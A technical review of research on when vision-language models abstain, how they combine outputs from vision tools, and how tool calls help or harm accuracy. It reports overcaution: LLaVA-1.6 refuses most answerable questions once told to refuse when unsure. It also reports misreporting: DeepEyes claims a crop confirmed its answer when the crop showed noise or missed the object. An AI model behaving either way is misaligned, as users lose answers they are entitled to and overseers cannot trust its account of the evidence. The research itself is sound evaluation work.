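BLIP-2 tended to make up an answer when the picture did not contain one. Zhu and colleagues therefore added an instruction to its prompt: "If you are not sure about the answer, say you don't know honestly." For a photograph showing only a pair of hands, BLIP-2 had guessed that they belonged to a young man. With the instruction, it replied "Don't know".

The test of this instruction used 1,800 questions about 200 web images. BLIP-2 expressed uncertainty on 147 of them. People who looked at the images judged 88 of those 147 unanswerable, and BLIP-2 would have answered another 30 wrongly. The instruction prevented these 118 wrong answers, but 674 wrong answers remained. The table gives reconstructed totals, which assume that the instruction changed only the 147 uncertain replies.

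| 1,800 questions | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 1,008 | 979 |
| Wrong answers | 792 | 674 |
| "Don't know" or similar | 0 | 147 |
| Accuracy of the answers given | 56% | 59% |

Zhu and colleagues report a reduction of about 15% in wrong answers. They count all 147 abstentions as wrong answers avoided, but the percentage matches only the 118 that replaced wrong answers, which are 14.9% of the original 792. The other 29 replaced right answers, so BLIP-2 gave up roughly one right answer for every four wrong ones it avoided. That is a good exchange, since declining 147 questions at random would have avoided only about 65 wrong answers.

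Most of the benefit came from questions that couldn't be answered from the picture. People could answer 59 of the questions to which BLIP-2 replied "don't know". If BLIP-2 had been made to answer those 59, it would have been wrong 51% of the time, compared with 41% on the questions it did answer, so "don't know" was only a weak sign that it would get an answerable question wrong.

BLIP-2's "don't know" answers were usually justified, but they caught only about one error in seven. The rest were silent errors that reached ChatGPT as ordinary answers. Nobody checked how many of those 674 questions were also unanswerable, so it is unknown how many of the errors were guesses and how many were misreadings. Later systems attach reliability labels to tool outputs or pass numerical confidence between experts, and both can express more degrees of doubt than "don't know".

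### Asking newer models to abstain

Similar instructions have had very different effects on later models. In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) told LLaVA-1.6, a small open vision-language model, to refuse when the evidence was insufficient. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested three stronger models from 2025 on questions they had made unanswerable, for instance by masking part of an image. Their standard prompt allowed the models to abstain, and a sterner one warned of consequences for wrong answers.

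| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, told to refuse if unsure | 37.5% → 6.1% | 33.2% → 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, sterner prompt | 60.7% → 59.7% | 1.2% → 41.7% |
| GPT-5, sterner prompt | 68.3% → 61.8% | 4.9% → 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B), sterner prompt | 50.0% → 47.3% | 4.0% → 18.2% |

LLaVA-1.6 became nearly useless because it refused to answer almost everything. The effect depends on the questions as well as the model, since the same instruction lowered its score by only 5 to 13 points on a second benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much more cautious with almost no loss in performance, although it still answered more than half of the unanswerable questions. Madhusudhan and colleagues also found that models abstained when evidence was absent but tried to interpret evidence that was degraded or contradictory. BLIP-2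 was similarly more likely to abstain when information was missing.

It may help to ask a model directly whether a question can be answered from the picture. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eleven models on unanswerable questions. The eight open models abstained on 11.4% of them and the three closed models on 16.3%. When asked whether the picture contained enough evidence for an answer, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models 94.9%. An agent could use this as a preliminary check, but the closed models also judged about 32% of the answerable questions unanswerable.

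He and Chen found that the internal activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, separated answerable from unanswerable questions quite well, even when the model answered both. They then trained models to choose between answering and abstaining before writing anything else. After training, the 7B version chose correctly 88.7% of the time, up from 59.3%. This training addresses unanswerable questions, but a model can still miscount the eggs in a picture after correctly deciding that the picture shows enough to count them.

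### Filtering replies by usefulness

If the vision model cannot flag its own errors, another component could select which of its replies the language model receives. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Filling the Image Information Gap for VQA*, built a filter to do this for questions that need both a picture and general knowledge. A language model reads a caption and the original question, then writes three more questions about the picture. BLIP-2 answers them, and the language model turns each question-answer pair into a statement. The filter scores the statements and passes on those that seem likely to help.

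A preliminary experiment showed why a filter was needed:

| Information added to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the new questions | 45.17% |
| All the new questions and answers | 45.25% |
| One pair chosen at random | 41.31% |
| The best pair for each question, chosen with the answer key | 63.52% |

Adding every reply made almost no difference, and adding one random reply lowered accuracy by nearly four points. The 63.52% is an upper bound that no real system could reach, because using the answer key to choose the best of several attempts also counts lucky guesses as correct.

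In the same set-up, the filter raised accuracy from 45.25% to 47.63%, closing about 13% of the gap to that bound. Adding the full method to three existing systems raised their scores on OK-VQA, the main benchmark, by an average of 2.15 points.

Wang and colleagues trained the filter on whether a statement led to a correct final answer, regardless of whether the statement was true. It can therefore discard a true but irrelevant detail and keep a false one that happens to point to the right answer. They did not measure wrong replies separately from missing information. In one printed example, the caption described a chicken sandwich, but the answer to a follow-up question identified the filling as ham. This shows that the method can correct errors, but how often it does so is unknown.

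### Two models in conversation

Wang and colleagues had the language model write each question without seeing the replies to the others. In the BeMyEyes system, which Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Be My Eyes*, two models converse. A small vision-language model, the perceiver, describes the picture to a large language model, the reasoner, which can ask for clarification or more detail. After at most five turns, the perceiver writes the final answer from the discussion, whereas in ChatCaptioner the model that wrote the final text could not see the picture.

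The researchers trained the perceiver on 12,145 conversations in which GPT-4o wrote both sides. They kept only conversations that reached the answer GPT-4o gave when it was given the picture directly, so the perceiver had no failed exchanges to learn from.

The text-only DeepSeek-R1 scored 57.2% on MMMU Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, when the 7B Qwen2.5-VL served as its perceiver. It scored 36.8% without any visual information, and the perceiver alone scored 39.8%. GPT-4o scored 56.7% with direct access to the images. Most of the benefit came from the perceiver's first description. With GPT-4 as the reasoner, further turns added only 0.6 to 1.8 points across four benchmarks.

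The reasoner labelled "GPT-4" in these experiments was GPT-4o with text input only. With the perceiver's help it scored 49.9% on MMMU Pro, 6.8 points below GPT-4o with the images. Huang and colleagues found a sizeable group of questions that GPT-4o answered correctly alone but the pair got wrong, "often due to perception or communication errors". They don't count false descriptions and omitted details separately. A reasoner might recover an omitted detail by asking for it, but little would prompt it to ask about a false detail that sounds plausible.

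Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs*, give a rough breakdown of the causes of errors in VISTA, a similar system. Human annotators examined 100 wrong final answers and traced 56% to the vision model and 28% to the language model. The vision model's share is much lower than in ChatCaptioner, perhaps because VISTA's language model has to reason its way to an answer and so has more chances to make mistakes. The 56% again combines incorrect perception with rejections of questions that the vision model should have answered.

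VISTA's vision model answers simple questions, such as those about colours, positions and counts, and returns a fixed refusal to any question that needs inference. With the trained version of the language model, this rule raised accuracy from 51.4% to 53.8% on pictures with misleading context and lowered it from 77.3% to 76.4% on ordinary ones. The rule does not address wrong answers to the simple questions it allows.

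In one example, the vision model repeatedly answered "two" when asked how many people were in a picture, because it had confused people with sculptures. The language model then asked what was in the picture and how many sculptures there were, and overrode the count because it conflicted with the new answers. Unlike ChatCaptioner, VISTA sends the vision model only the current question and the picture, so the earlier "two" could not influence those answers. Ye and colleagues do not report how often the language model corrects such errors.

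### Training the describer on what the reasoner asked

Follow-up questions can also serve as a training signal. *Clarification as Supervision* (Gkountouras and Titov, 2025) presents Adaptive-Clarification Reinforcement Learning, a method that trains a small vision-language model to write descriptions for a fixed text-only reasoner that solves mathematical problems. During training, the reasoner may answer from the description or ask for a missing detail, which a frozen copy of the original vision model supplies. The describer receives a reward of 1 if the reasoner answers correctly without asking, 0.7 if it answers correctly after asking, and 0 if the answer is wrong. This encourages the describer to include the needed details from the start. In normal use, the reasoner gets one description and cannot ask questions.

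With a 3B describer, average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 39.0% to 43.4%. Rewarding only correct answers raised it to 40.3%, so the partial reward accounts for most of the gain. When the researchers allowed questions again as a test, the reasoner asked questions on 30.3% of the problems in MathVerse, one of the benchmarks, compared with 49.6% when the describer had been rewarded only for correct answers.

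Those remaining questions did not help on MathVerse, where accuracy fell from 36.8% without clarification to 34.3% with it. On a second benchmark, MathVision, accuracy rose by about one point. Gkountouras and Titov suggest that further replies can introduce noise when the description is already good. If the untrained copy still supplied the replies, as in training, the reasoner was adding a weaker model's reading to a better description, which may also have lowered accuracy. The MathVerse loss is only about 23 problems, so some of it may be due to chance.

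They also conclude that the remaining requests were for critical details, because accuracy drops sharply when the reasoner cannot ask. The figures don't support this. The reported drop of 14.2 points on MathVision is the difference between accuracy on all problems and accuracy on those where the reasoner asked, both measured without clarification. It shows that the reasoner asked about harder problems, but not that the replies helped.

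The study uses the number of requests to measure missing information, but it does not measure false descriptions. If the describer gives an angle of 40° as 50°, the description looks complete, so nothing prompts the reasoner to request more information. The reward of 0 for a wrong answer discourages such errors, but it does not distinguish them from errors in reasoning.

### Do models ask when they are unsure?

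All these conversations depend on the questioner recognising when it needs to ask. Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, tested this with a game in which a vision-language model sees three grids of coloured squares and must pick the one that a person has described, for example as "Bottom left is bright pink". The researchers had each model answer five times, taking the majority answer as its choice and the level of agreement as its confidence. They then repeated the task, telling the models to ask a question when uncertain.

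| Model | Accuracy without asking | Confidence | Share of rounds in which it asked | First-test accuracy on those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 88% | 0% | – |

GPT-5-mini asked mostly sensibly, since it tended to ask in rounds it found harder. By these figures, it asked in roughly 40% of the rounds it got wrong, though most of its questions came in rounds it got right. The larger Qwen model's questions were unrelated to its errors in this sample of 481 rounds, but on the full dataset it asked somewhat more often in rounds it got wrong. The smaller Qwen model never asked, although it was wrong almost half the time.

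One of the researchers, who could see the right grid, then answered the larger Qwen model's 116 questions. Only 42% were relevant to the task. Many were generic, such as a request to clarify which grid the speaker meant, and the researcher answered those with a clearer description of the grid. The model's accuracy on these rounds fell from 77.6% to 74.1%, while its confidence rose from 87% to 90%. The drop is only four rounds and could easily be chance, but the researcher's answers did not measurably improve accuracy.

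## Counting the tool calls that help and the ones that harm

An agent's accuracy can stay almost the same when tools correct some of its answers and make others wrong. *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) counts both kinds of change across 15,782 tool calls, then introduces a filter that blocks some calls before the tool runs.

The agent is a vision-language model that receives the image. At each step it writes a short thought, then calls a tool or gives its final answer. Most of the tests use Qwen3-VL-30B, an open model from 2025, and some use the larger Qwen3-VL-235B. The agent has six tools: a text reader, an object detector, a version of the detector for small objects, a segmentation model that marks an object's exact outline, a depth estimator and a cropping tool. The detector returns coordinates and a copy of the image with boxes drawn on it, while the text reader returns only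 text.

The researchers tested the agent on 6,348 questions from five benchmarks. V\*Bench (191 questions) requires finding small details, and CV-Bench (2,638) covers counting, depth and distance. Two versions of HR-Bench (800 each) use very large images, and MME-RealWorld-Lite (1,919) covers everyday scenes. With unrestricted access to the tools, the agent averaged 2.73 calls per question.

### An answer before and after each call

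Liu and colleagues measured the effect of each tool call with a forced-answer probe. Just before and just after each call, they made the agent choose one answer option using only the information it had so far. Suppose a carton holds six eggs. If the agent answers "six eggs" before calling a detector and "four eggs" afterwards, the call counts as harmful. The probes did not become part of the agent's dialogue.

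In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a similar count for DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that write and run code to crop images or do calculations. They compared each agent's final answers with its answers in a second run, where the prompt forbade tools.

| Agent | Unit counted | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Tool calls | 11.8% | 9.9% | 78.3% |
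| DeepEyesV2 | Questions with a tool call | 9.3% | 9.4% | 81.3% |
| Thyme | Questions with a tool call | 4.5% | 4.0% | 91.6% |

In all three agents, the harm from tool calls nearly cancelled the help, but the calls did not work at random. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 answered about 62% of the questions in the table correctly. Tools corrected roughly 24% of its wrong answers and made 15% of its right answers wrong. The two effects were close in total because it had many more right answers than wrong ones.

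The 78.3% combines right answers that stayed right with wrong answers that stayed wrong. It presumably also includes calls that replaced one wrong answer with another, since the classification has no separate category for them. When an answer did not change, the tool's output may have confirmed it, or the agent may have ignored the output. Other studies test which of these happened by removing or altering what the tool returns.

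The probe also misses delayed effects. A detector might locate a distant sign without changing the agent's answer, and a crop of that area might then make the sign legible. The probe would count only the crop as helpful. The comparison by Guo and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses final answers, but it cannot show which call was responsible.

Some of the changes in both directions are probably noise, because any added text can change a model's answer when it is close to evenly split between two options. Liu and colleagues do not report a control that replaces some tool outputs with a neutral message, which would have shown how often this happens.

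Helpful calls still outnumbered harmful ones by about 300, equivalent to nearly 5 percentage points of accuracy over the 6,348 questions. That figure is for immediate answers. The gain in final answers could be much smaller, because the agent might have corrected itself by reasoning further without the tool's output.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tracked help and harm while training two small models to crop and enlarge parts of an image. They divided the effect of having the tool into four parts:

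accuracy with tool − accuracy without tool = (call gain + no-call gain) − (call harm + no-call harm)

Call harm is the product of three quantities: the share of questions the model gets right without the tool, the chance that it calls the tool on those questions, and the chance that its answer is then wrong. Training steadily reduced total harm, but the gain from repairing wrong answers levelled off in one model and declined in the other.

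The no-call terms are there because a tool's description in the prompt can change a model's answers even if the model never calls the tool. Before further training, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 53.0% without the tool and 40.0% when the prompt described the tool but the researchers blocked its use. The forced-answer probe cannot detect this effect because the description is present both before and after each call. With the tool working, the model, which its developers had already trained to crop and enlarge images, scored 61.2%, so help and harm need not be nearly equal.

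### When the tool was wrong and the agent was right

To test whether false outputs caused some of the harm, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 calls and had a vision-language model judge each output against the image. The judge rated 802 outputs checkable. In 309 of those cases, the output was wrong and the agent's answer before the call was right. The agent then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those 309 cases, or 13.9%.

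This rate is close to *h* in the earlier formula, the chance that an incorrect output overturns a right answer. If *h* were 0.139 rather than 0.5, the stronger agent in the worked example would gain 2.8 points from the specialist instead of losing 2.1.

The 13.9% is a shaky estimate, however, and Liu and colleagues themselves treat it as rough. They ran the judge twice, and the two runs disagreed on 35% of the outputs, either about whether the output was checkable or about whether it was correct. The judge's labels also imply that at least 38% of the checkable outputs were wrong, which is a high error rate, and some of those outputs may have been correct.

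A more serious problem is that false outputs are not compared with correct ones. Harmful changes followed 9.9% of all calls. If the agent was right before about 71% of its calls, which is close to its final accuracy, it abandoned a right answer after 13.9% of those calls, counting both correct and false outputs. False outputs would then be no more harmful than average. The true share could be higher or lower than 71%, but without the rate for correct outputs, the 43 cases are weak evidence that the agent trusted its tools too much.

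### A detector that denies a visible object

The second test leaves much less doubt about the cause. Liu and colleagues took photographs from Visual Genome, a public dataset with labelled objects, and chose objects known to be present. In place of a real detector's output, they inserted a message that the detector had either found the object with high confidence or not found it. They then asked the model whether the object was visible and recorded the probability it gave to "yes".

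| Prompt | After a true message | After a false message |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Sceptical | 0.991 | 0.461 |

The sceptical prompt was an instruction to distrust tool outputs that contradicted the visual evidence. It recovered only part of the loss, and on average the model still gave "yes" a probability below 0.5 when the object was clearly visible.

These figures are average probabilities, but they imply a minimum number of changed answers. For the average to be as low as 0.142, the probability of "yes" must have been below one half for at least 72% of the objects, more than five times the 13.9% from the first test.

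The test has no condition without a message, so the true message may have contributed to the 0.993. Every object was also present, so a model that ignored detectors completely would have done perfectly. The results therefore don't show whether the sceptical prompt would also make the model reject a detector's correct report that an object is absent. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) reports that prompting models to verify results makes them adopt fewer false outputs from web search, code and other language models.

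Earlier models also followed false text over images, and instructions helped only slightly. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models images with false descriptions and a warning that the text might contain errors. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL-7B on everyday photographs fell from 85.5% to 50.8%. Its preference for the text was 14.2% when it was told to focus on the image and 16.8% when it was told to focus on the text. The false descriptions did not lower Claude Sonnet's accuracy on the same photographs, which was 66.9% without them and 68.2% with them. All these models are now long out of date.

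### Why the two tests disagree

The main reason is probably that the planted message answered the question outright. The model had to decide whether an object was visible, and the message said it was not. Real errors are often less direct. If a detector draws a box around the wrong lamp, the mistake may not affect a question about the colour of the door.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer a way to make this precise. They gave four small open models an image and a passage of text that supported different answers, and predicted which answer each model would prefer:

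*s* = β<sub>T</sub>*e*<sub>T</sub> + β<sub>V</sub>*e*<sub>V</sub> + π

Here *s* is the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer, so a positive value means the model is more likely to give the text's answer. The term *e*<sub>T</sub> is the evidence from the text, and *e*<sub>V</sub> is the evidence from the image, which is negative when it favours the image's answer. The β terms are the weights the model gives each source, and π is its preference when it has only the question. The researchers measured the evidence by showing the model each source alone.

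With clear images and undamaged text, the evidence from the text was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the evidence from the image. Barua and colleagues expected this, because the answer is written in the text, while the model has to interpret the image. On one set of real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B gave text about two-thirds of the weight it gave images, but the text evidence was 2.9 times as strong, so the text still contributed nearly twice as much to the decision. A model can therefore follow a false statement even if it weights images more heavily than text.

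Barua and colleagues did not test tool outputs, but their account fits both of Liu and colleagues' results. "No object detected" is about as direct as textual evidence gets. A misplaced box is weaker evidence for any particular answer, and the agent can check it against the image more easily than it can check a report that nothing was found.

How much the agent knows without the tool also matters. The first test included only cases where the agent already had the right answer, sometimes with support from earlier calls. *RSure-Agent* (2026) examines agents that analyse satellite and aerial images, where at least 88.1% of the tasks depend on what the tools return. When those tasks contained a false output, the error propagated in at least 82.0% of them. Many of these agents probably had no answer of their own.

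The 13.9% is therefore a rough figure for a mix of tool errors in an agent that can often succeed without its tools. The controlled test shows what can happen when a specialist model's output directly contradicts the image on the point in question. Missed objects in detection tasks and missed findings on X-rays are errors of this kind.

### A gate in front of the tools

Liu and colleagues concluded that keeping a misleading output out of the dialogue may be more reliable than asking the agent to discount it. Their remedy, ToolGate, is a small classifier that either allows or skips each proposed tool call.

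Ideally, the gate would estimate the call's value of information:

value = P(final answer correct | run the call) − P(final answer correct | skip it)

A call is worth running if this difference is large enough to justify the time and compute it takes. But once the agent has read the detector's output in a recorded run, we can't observe what it would have answered without it.

The researchers therefore trained the gate on a stand-in label. They marked a call as worth running only if the forced answer changed from wrong to right and the agent's final answer was also right. They marked all other calls as not worth running. This groups harmful calls with useless ones and with those whose benefit is delayed, so the gate isn't specifically trained to recognise harm.

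The gate receives a text record of the question, the agent's earlier thoughts, its previous calls and their outputs, and the proposed call, but it does not receive the image. A small language model converts this text into 384 numbers. Nine more numbers record how many steps the agent has taken, whether this is its first call, whether it has already used the same tool, and which of the six tools it proposes to call.

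Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results and a constant to get a total *z*. It then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>)

If *p* is at least 0.5, the tool runs. Otherwise the agent receives a fixed skip message and continues without the output. The decision takes less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor core.

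Only 5.5% of the calls in one of the training sets had the positive label, and the researchers weighted the two classes equally to compensate. A score of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a chance of roughly 5.5%, not 50%, that the call is worth running, and the gate runs calls that look more promising than average. It is only moderately good at distinguishing the two classes. Given one call with the positive label and one without, it ranks the positive one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

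In one of the printed examples, the question is how many stones are in an image. Without the gate, the agent called the detector, which found three, and answered "three". With the gate, *p* was 0.31, the call did not run, and the agent answered "four". The gate could not have predicted whether the detector would miscount these stones, because it had neither the image nor the detector's reply.

In all three printed examples, the sentence "I already have enough evidence to answer the question" follows the skip. If this is the fixed skip message, it encourages the agent to stop as well as withholding an output, so some of the savings might come from its wording. A comparison with a neutral message would test this.

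### What the gate saved

Liu and colleagues trained some gates on the agent's runs from the five test benchmarks (in-domain) and others on runs from different datasets (out-of-domain). "Cost" in the table is the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) relative to the same agent without a gate.

| Agent | Gate's training | Average accuracy | Cost | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
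| Qwen3-VL-30B | No gate | 70.83% | 100% | 2.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Out-of-domain | 71.15% | 64% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | In-domain | 72.48% | 67% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No gate | 75.22% | 100% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | Out-of-domain | 75.30% | 69% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | In-domain | 73.90% | 63% | – |

The best-supported result is that the gates cut costs by about a third. With out-of-domain training, average accuracy hardly changed, but the larger agent's accuracy fell slightly on the two sets of very large images, from 81.9% to 80.5% and from 78.2% to 77.0%. Liu and colleagues warn that a gate can suppress evidence the agent needs for small objects and text, which may explain these losses.

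The gain of 1.65 points from in-domain training is less convincing. The training runs covered all or nearly all of the questions in the test sets (191 from V\*Bench, 797 and 800 from the two versions of HR-Bench, and 1,919 from MME-RealWorld-Lite), so the gate probably trained on many of the questions used to evaluate it. It has fewer than 400 weights and could not have memorised many answers, but the gain is still weak evidence of how the gate would perform on new questions. Liu and colleagues do not present it as evidence of generalisation. With the larger agent, in-domain training lowered accuracy by 1.32 points.

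Most of that gain was also possible without judging individual calls. A gate that used only the name of the tool being called raised accuracy by 1.31 points, though it saved less. One that used only the text record lowered accuracy slightly. Some tools in this set were evidently not worth calling in general, and a developer might get much of the benefit by removing or restricting them.

Liu and colleagues do not report how the agent performs without tools, so the value of the remaining calls is hard to judge. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, the smaller agent made 0.31 calls per question and scored 71.47%, still slightly above its score with unrestricted tools. The larger agent made 0.05 calls per question and scored 74.37%, less than a point below its original score. On these benchmarks, the tools seem to have added little to the final answers.

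The near-equal rates of help and harm may partly reflect an agent that was not well prepared for its tools. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the 30B model's scores with tools as 89.5% on V\*Bench and 82.5% and 79.3% on the two versions of HR-Bench. Liu and colleagues' unrestricted agent scored 75.9%, 76.1% and 72.6%. The Qwen3-VL developers had trained their model to use tools over several steps, though they may also have tested a different variant from the one Liu and colleagues used.

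Asking the agent to limit its own tool calls worked less well than the gate. When Liu and colleagues told it to judge whether each tool was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%. An instruction to use tools sparingly reduced the calls only to 2.40 and the cost by 1%, with accuracy at 69.8%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) explains that such instructions can be too blunt because they also suppress calls on hard tasks, where one small model lost about 2.5 times as much accuracy per avoided call as on easy tasks.

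Training the agent itself may be more precise. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) trained an agent with rewards for necessary calls, and only 1.0% of its calls repeated earlier requests for evidence. The share was 13.5% when the training left out the part that discouraged repetition. Choosing the wrong tool remained the most common failure.

Neither method checks whether a tool's output is true. ToolGate decides whether to allow a call before the output exists, so it can't distinguish a detector that will count correctly from one that will miss an object. It runs fewer tools, so the agent receives fewer false outputs but also fewer correct ones. When ToolGate allows a call, the agent is as vulnerable to a false output as it would be without ToolGate.

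*RSure-Agent* requires tools to return evidence of how they reached a result and checks this evidence before accepting the output. The checks are stricter for tools with a poor record on that type of task. This lowered the rate of error propagation by 21.3 to 25.9 percentage points from at least 82.0%, so more than half of the tasks with a false tool output were probably still affected.

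## Agents that call visual tools but may not use what they return

A wrong output can mislead an agent only if the agent uses it. The opposite of over-trust is neglect, in which an agent calls a tool and then answers as if the tool had returned nothing. Neglect protects an agent from wrong outputs but also leads it to ignore correct ones. In *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), models solving text-only mathematics problems sometimes kept to their own reasoning after a tool had returned the correct result. This neglect accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every pairing of four models with four datasets.

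The most direct evidence on whether agents use what visual tools return comes from tools that crop and enlarge part of a picture. Researchers can easily replace the crop and see whether the agent's answer changes, although a crop, unlike a specialist model's output, contains no judgement about what the picture shows.

### Replacing the crops

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, tested six small open models on five benchmarks of fine visual detail. They ran each model with and without its tool. They also let the model request crops as usual, but replaced each crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the image. On V\*Bench they also tried coloured noise and a solid black patch as replacements. The model could respond by requesting more crops, up to a limit of 12 calls. The table gives accuracy on V\*Bench.

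| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Noise | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 82.2% | 83.8% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 82.2% | 81.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 61.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 48.7% | 53.9% |

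The false crops barely changed the scores of the first three models, but the scores of the other three fell drastically. The models split in much the same way on the other benchmarks, except that Pixel Reasoner lost 15.1 points on one.

An agent that rarely calls its cropping tool can keep a steady score when the crops are replaced, even if it uses the crops it gets. Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions, so most of its answers involved no crop to replace. DeepEyes made about one call per question, and its accuracy was almost identical with real crops, false crops and no crops, which is much stronger evidence that it ignored the crops.

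Much of the collapse of the other three came from counting runs that went past the limit without an answer as wrong, rather than from over-trust. These models often detected that a crop did not match their request and called the tool again. With random crops, Qwen3-VL-8B's calls rose from 1.1 to 6.5 per question, and 59% of its runs reached the limit. When Wang and colleagues made the models answer at that point, accuracy with random crops rose to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for the 4B version, but only to 36.6% for Mini-o3.

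Missing visual evidence can't fully explain the remaining loss, though Wang and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to it. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.2% with no crops at all, 11 points higher than with false crops. The model may have treated some of the false crops as correct, or a long record of failed attempts may have disrupted its reasoning.

Both Qwen3-VL models did better with blank patches than with random crops, and Wang and colleagues conclude that plausible corruption fools them. A simpler explanation seems to be that random crops keep the model trying until it reaches the limit. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 31 points lower with random crops than with blanks, and the share of its runs that reached the limit was 33 points higher. The model may take a blank patch as a sign that the tool is broken and return to the original image, but take a picture of the wrong place as a sign of poor aim and try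 again. The pattern also isn't general, since noise is an obvious failure but hurt Qwen3-VL-8B as much as random crops did, and Mini-o3 did worst with blanks.

### What the models wrote about the crops

In one V\*Bench question, the model must identify whether a glove is made of rubber, cotton, Kevlar or leather. When Mini-o3 received a random crop, it wrote that it had missed the glove, then selected a new region. When Qwen3-VL-8B received a blank patch, it wrote an apology for a "technical issue", went back to the original image and inferred that a thin blue glove used around food was probably rubber. DeepEyes had already suggested rubber before it requested a crop. After receiving noise, it wrote that the glove "is indeed made of a flexible material" and answered rubber.

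Qwen3-VL-8B and DeepEyes gave the same answer, but only Qwen3-VL-8B identified the tool's output as useless. DeepEyes described a confirmation that the tool had not provided.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, measured how often models misdescribe crops in this way. They replaced each model's first crop with one that either contained the object in question or missed it, then checked whether the model claimed to see the object.

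| Model | Claimed to see an absent object | Claimed not to see a visible object |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTWI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

DeepEyes claimed to see the object almost regardless of what the crop showed, so its transcripts can't be used to tell whether a crop supported the answer. Only 57% of its correct answers on V\*Bench came with a crop that contained the object, and the share for Pixel Reasoner was 43%. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward for crops that contained useful evidence because earlier agents often cropped the wrong place and still answered correctly. The model trained with this reward made the opposite error from DeepEyes and failed to report objects that its crops showed, so learning where to look evidently did not teach it to report what it saw there.

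Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training to see how the problem develops. The model's accuracy without tools rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it claimed to see absent objects rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suggest that the reward for correct answers is responsible, because as the model learns to answer more questions from the whole image, it can ignore the crop without losing reward.

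The paper's own model, FaithTWI, trained on questions that it answered better at the time with the right crop than without it. It also trained on images with the relevant evidence hidden, where the correct response was to say that the question could not be answered. Accuracy on V\*Bench rose from 78.5% for the base model to 90.1%. This supports the explanation, but the training also used new questions and a different reward, which may have contributed to the gain.

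### What a single crop contributes

Wang and colleagues also replaced one crop at a time. They measured the model's preference for the correct answer as

*g* = P(correct option) − P(strongest wrong option)

and compared its value after the real crop with its value after a random one:

visual evidence gain = *g*<sub>real</sub> − *g*<sub>random</sub>

The model makes the same request whether it receives the real crop or a random one, so comparing the two cancels out any effect of the request itself. DeepEyes's preference for the correct answer rose by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after a random one, so about 87% of the apparent benefit did not depend on the crop's content. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all the benefit came from what the crop showed.

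Wang and colleagues then sorted whole runs into groups, placing 73% of DeepEyes's runs and 71% of Qwen3-VL-8B's in "calling without looking". The label fits DeepEyes but is misleading for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose behaviour changed drastically when the crops were wrong. The group includes every run in which the model already strongly favoured the correct answer before its first crop. A crop that confirms such an answer can hardly raise *g* further, even if the model uses it.

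The group also includes runs in which every crop pushed the model towards a wrong answer, because the sorting rule checks only whether at least one crop helped. The model did use the crops in these runs, so they are closer to over-trust than to neglect.

### Questions the agents could already answer

In the earlier count by Guo and colleagues, most tool use did not change whether the answer was right. Their full count separates the questions the agent got right both with and without tools from those it got wrong both times.

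| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

The most common outcome was that the agent called a tool on a question it could answer without one. In mathematics and other reasoning tasks, DeepEyesV2 was right both with and without tools on 39.8% of questions, and wrong both ways on 37.1%.

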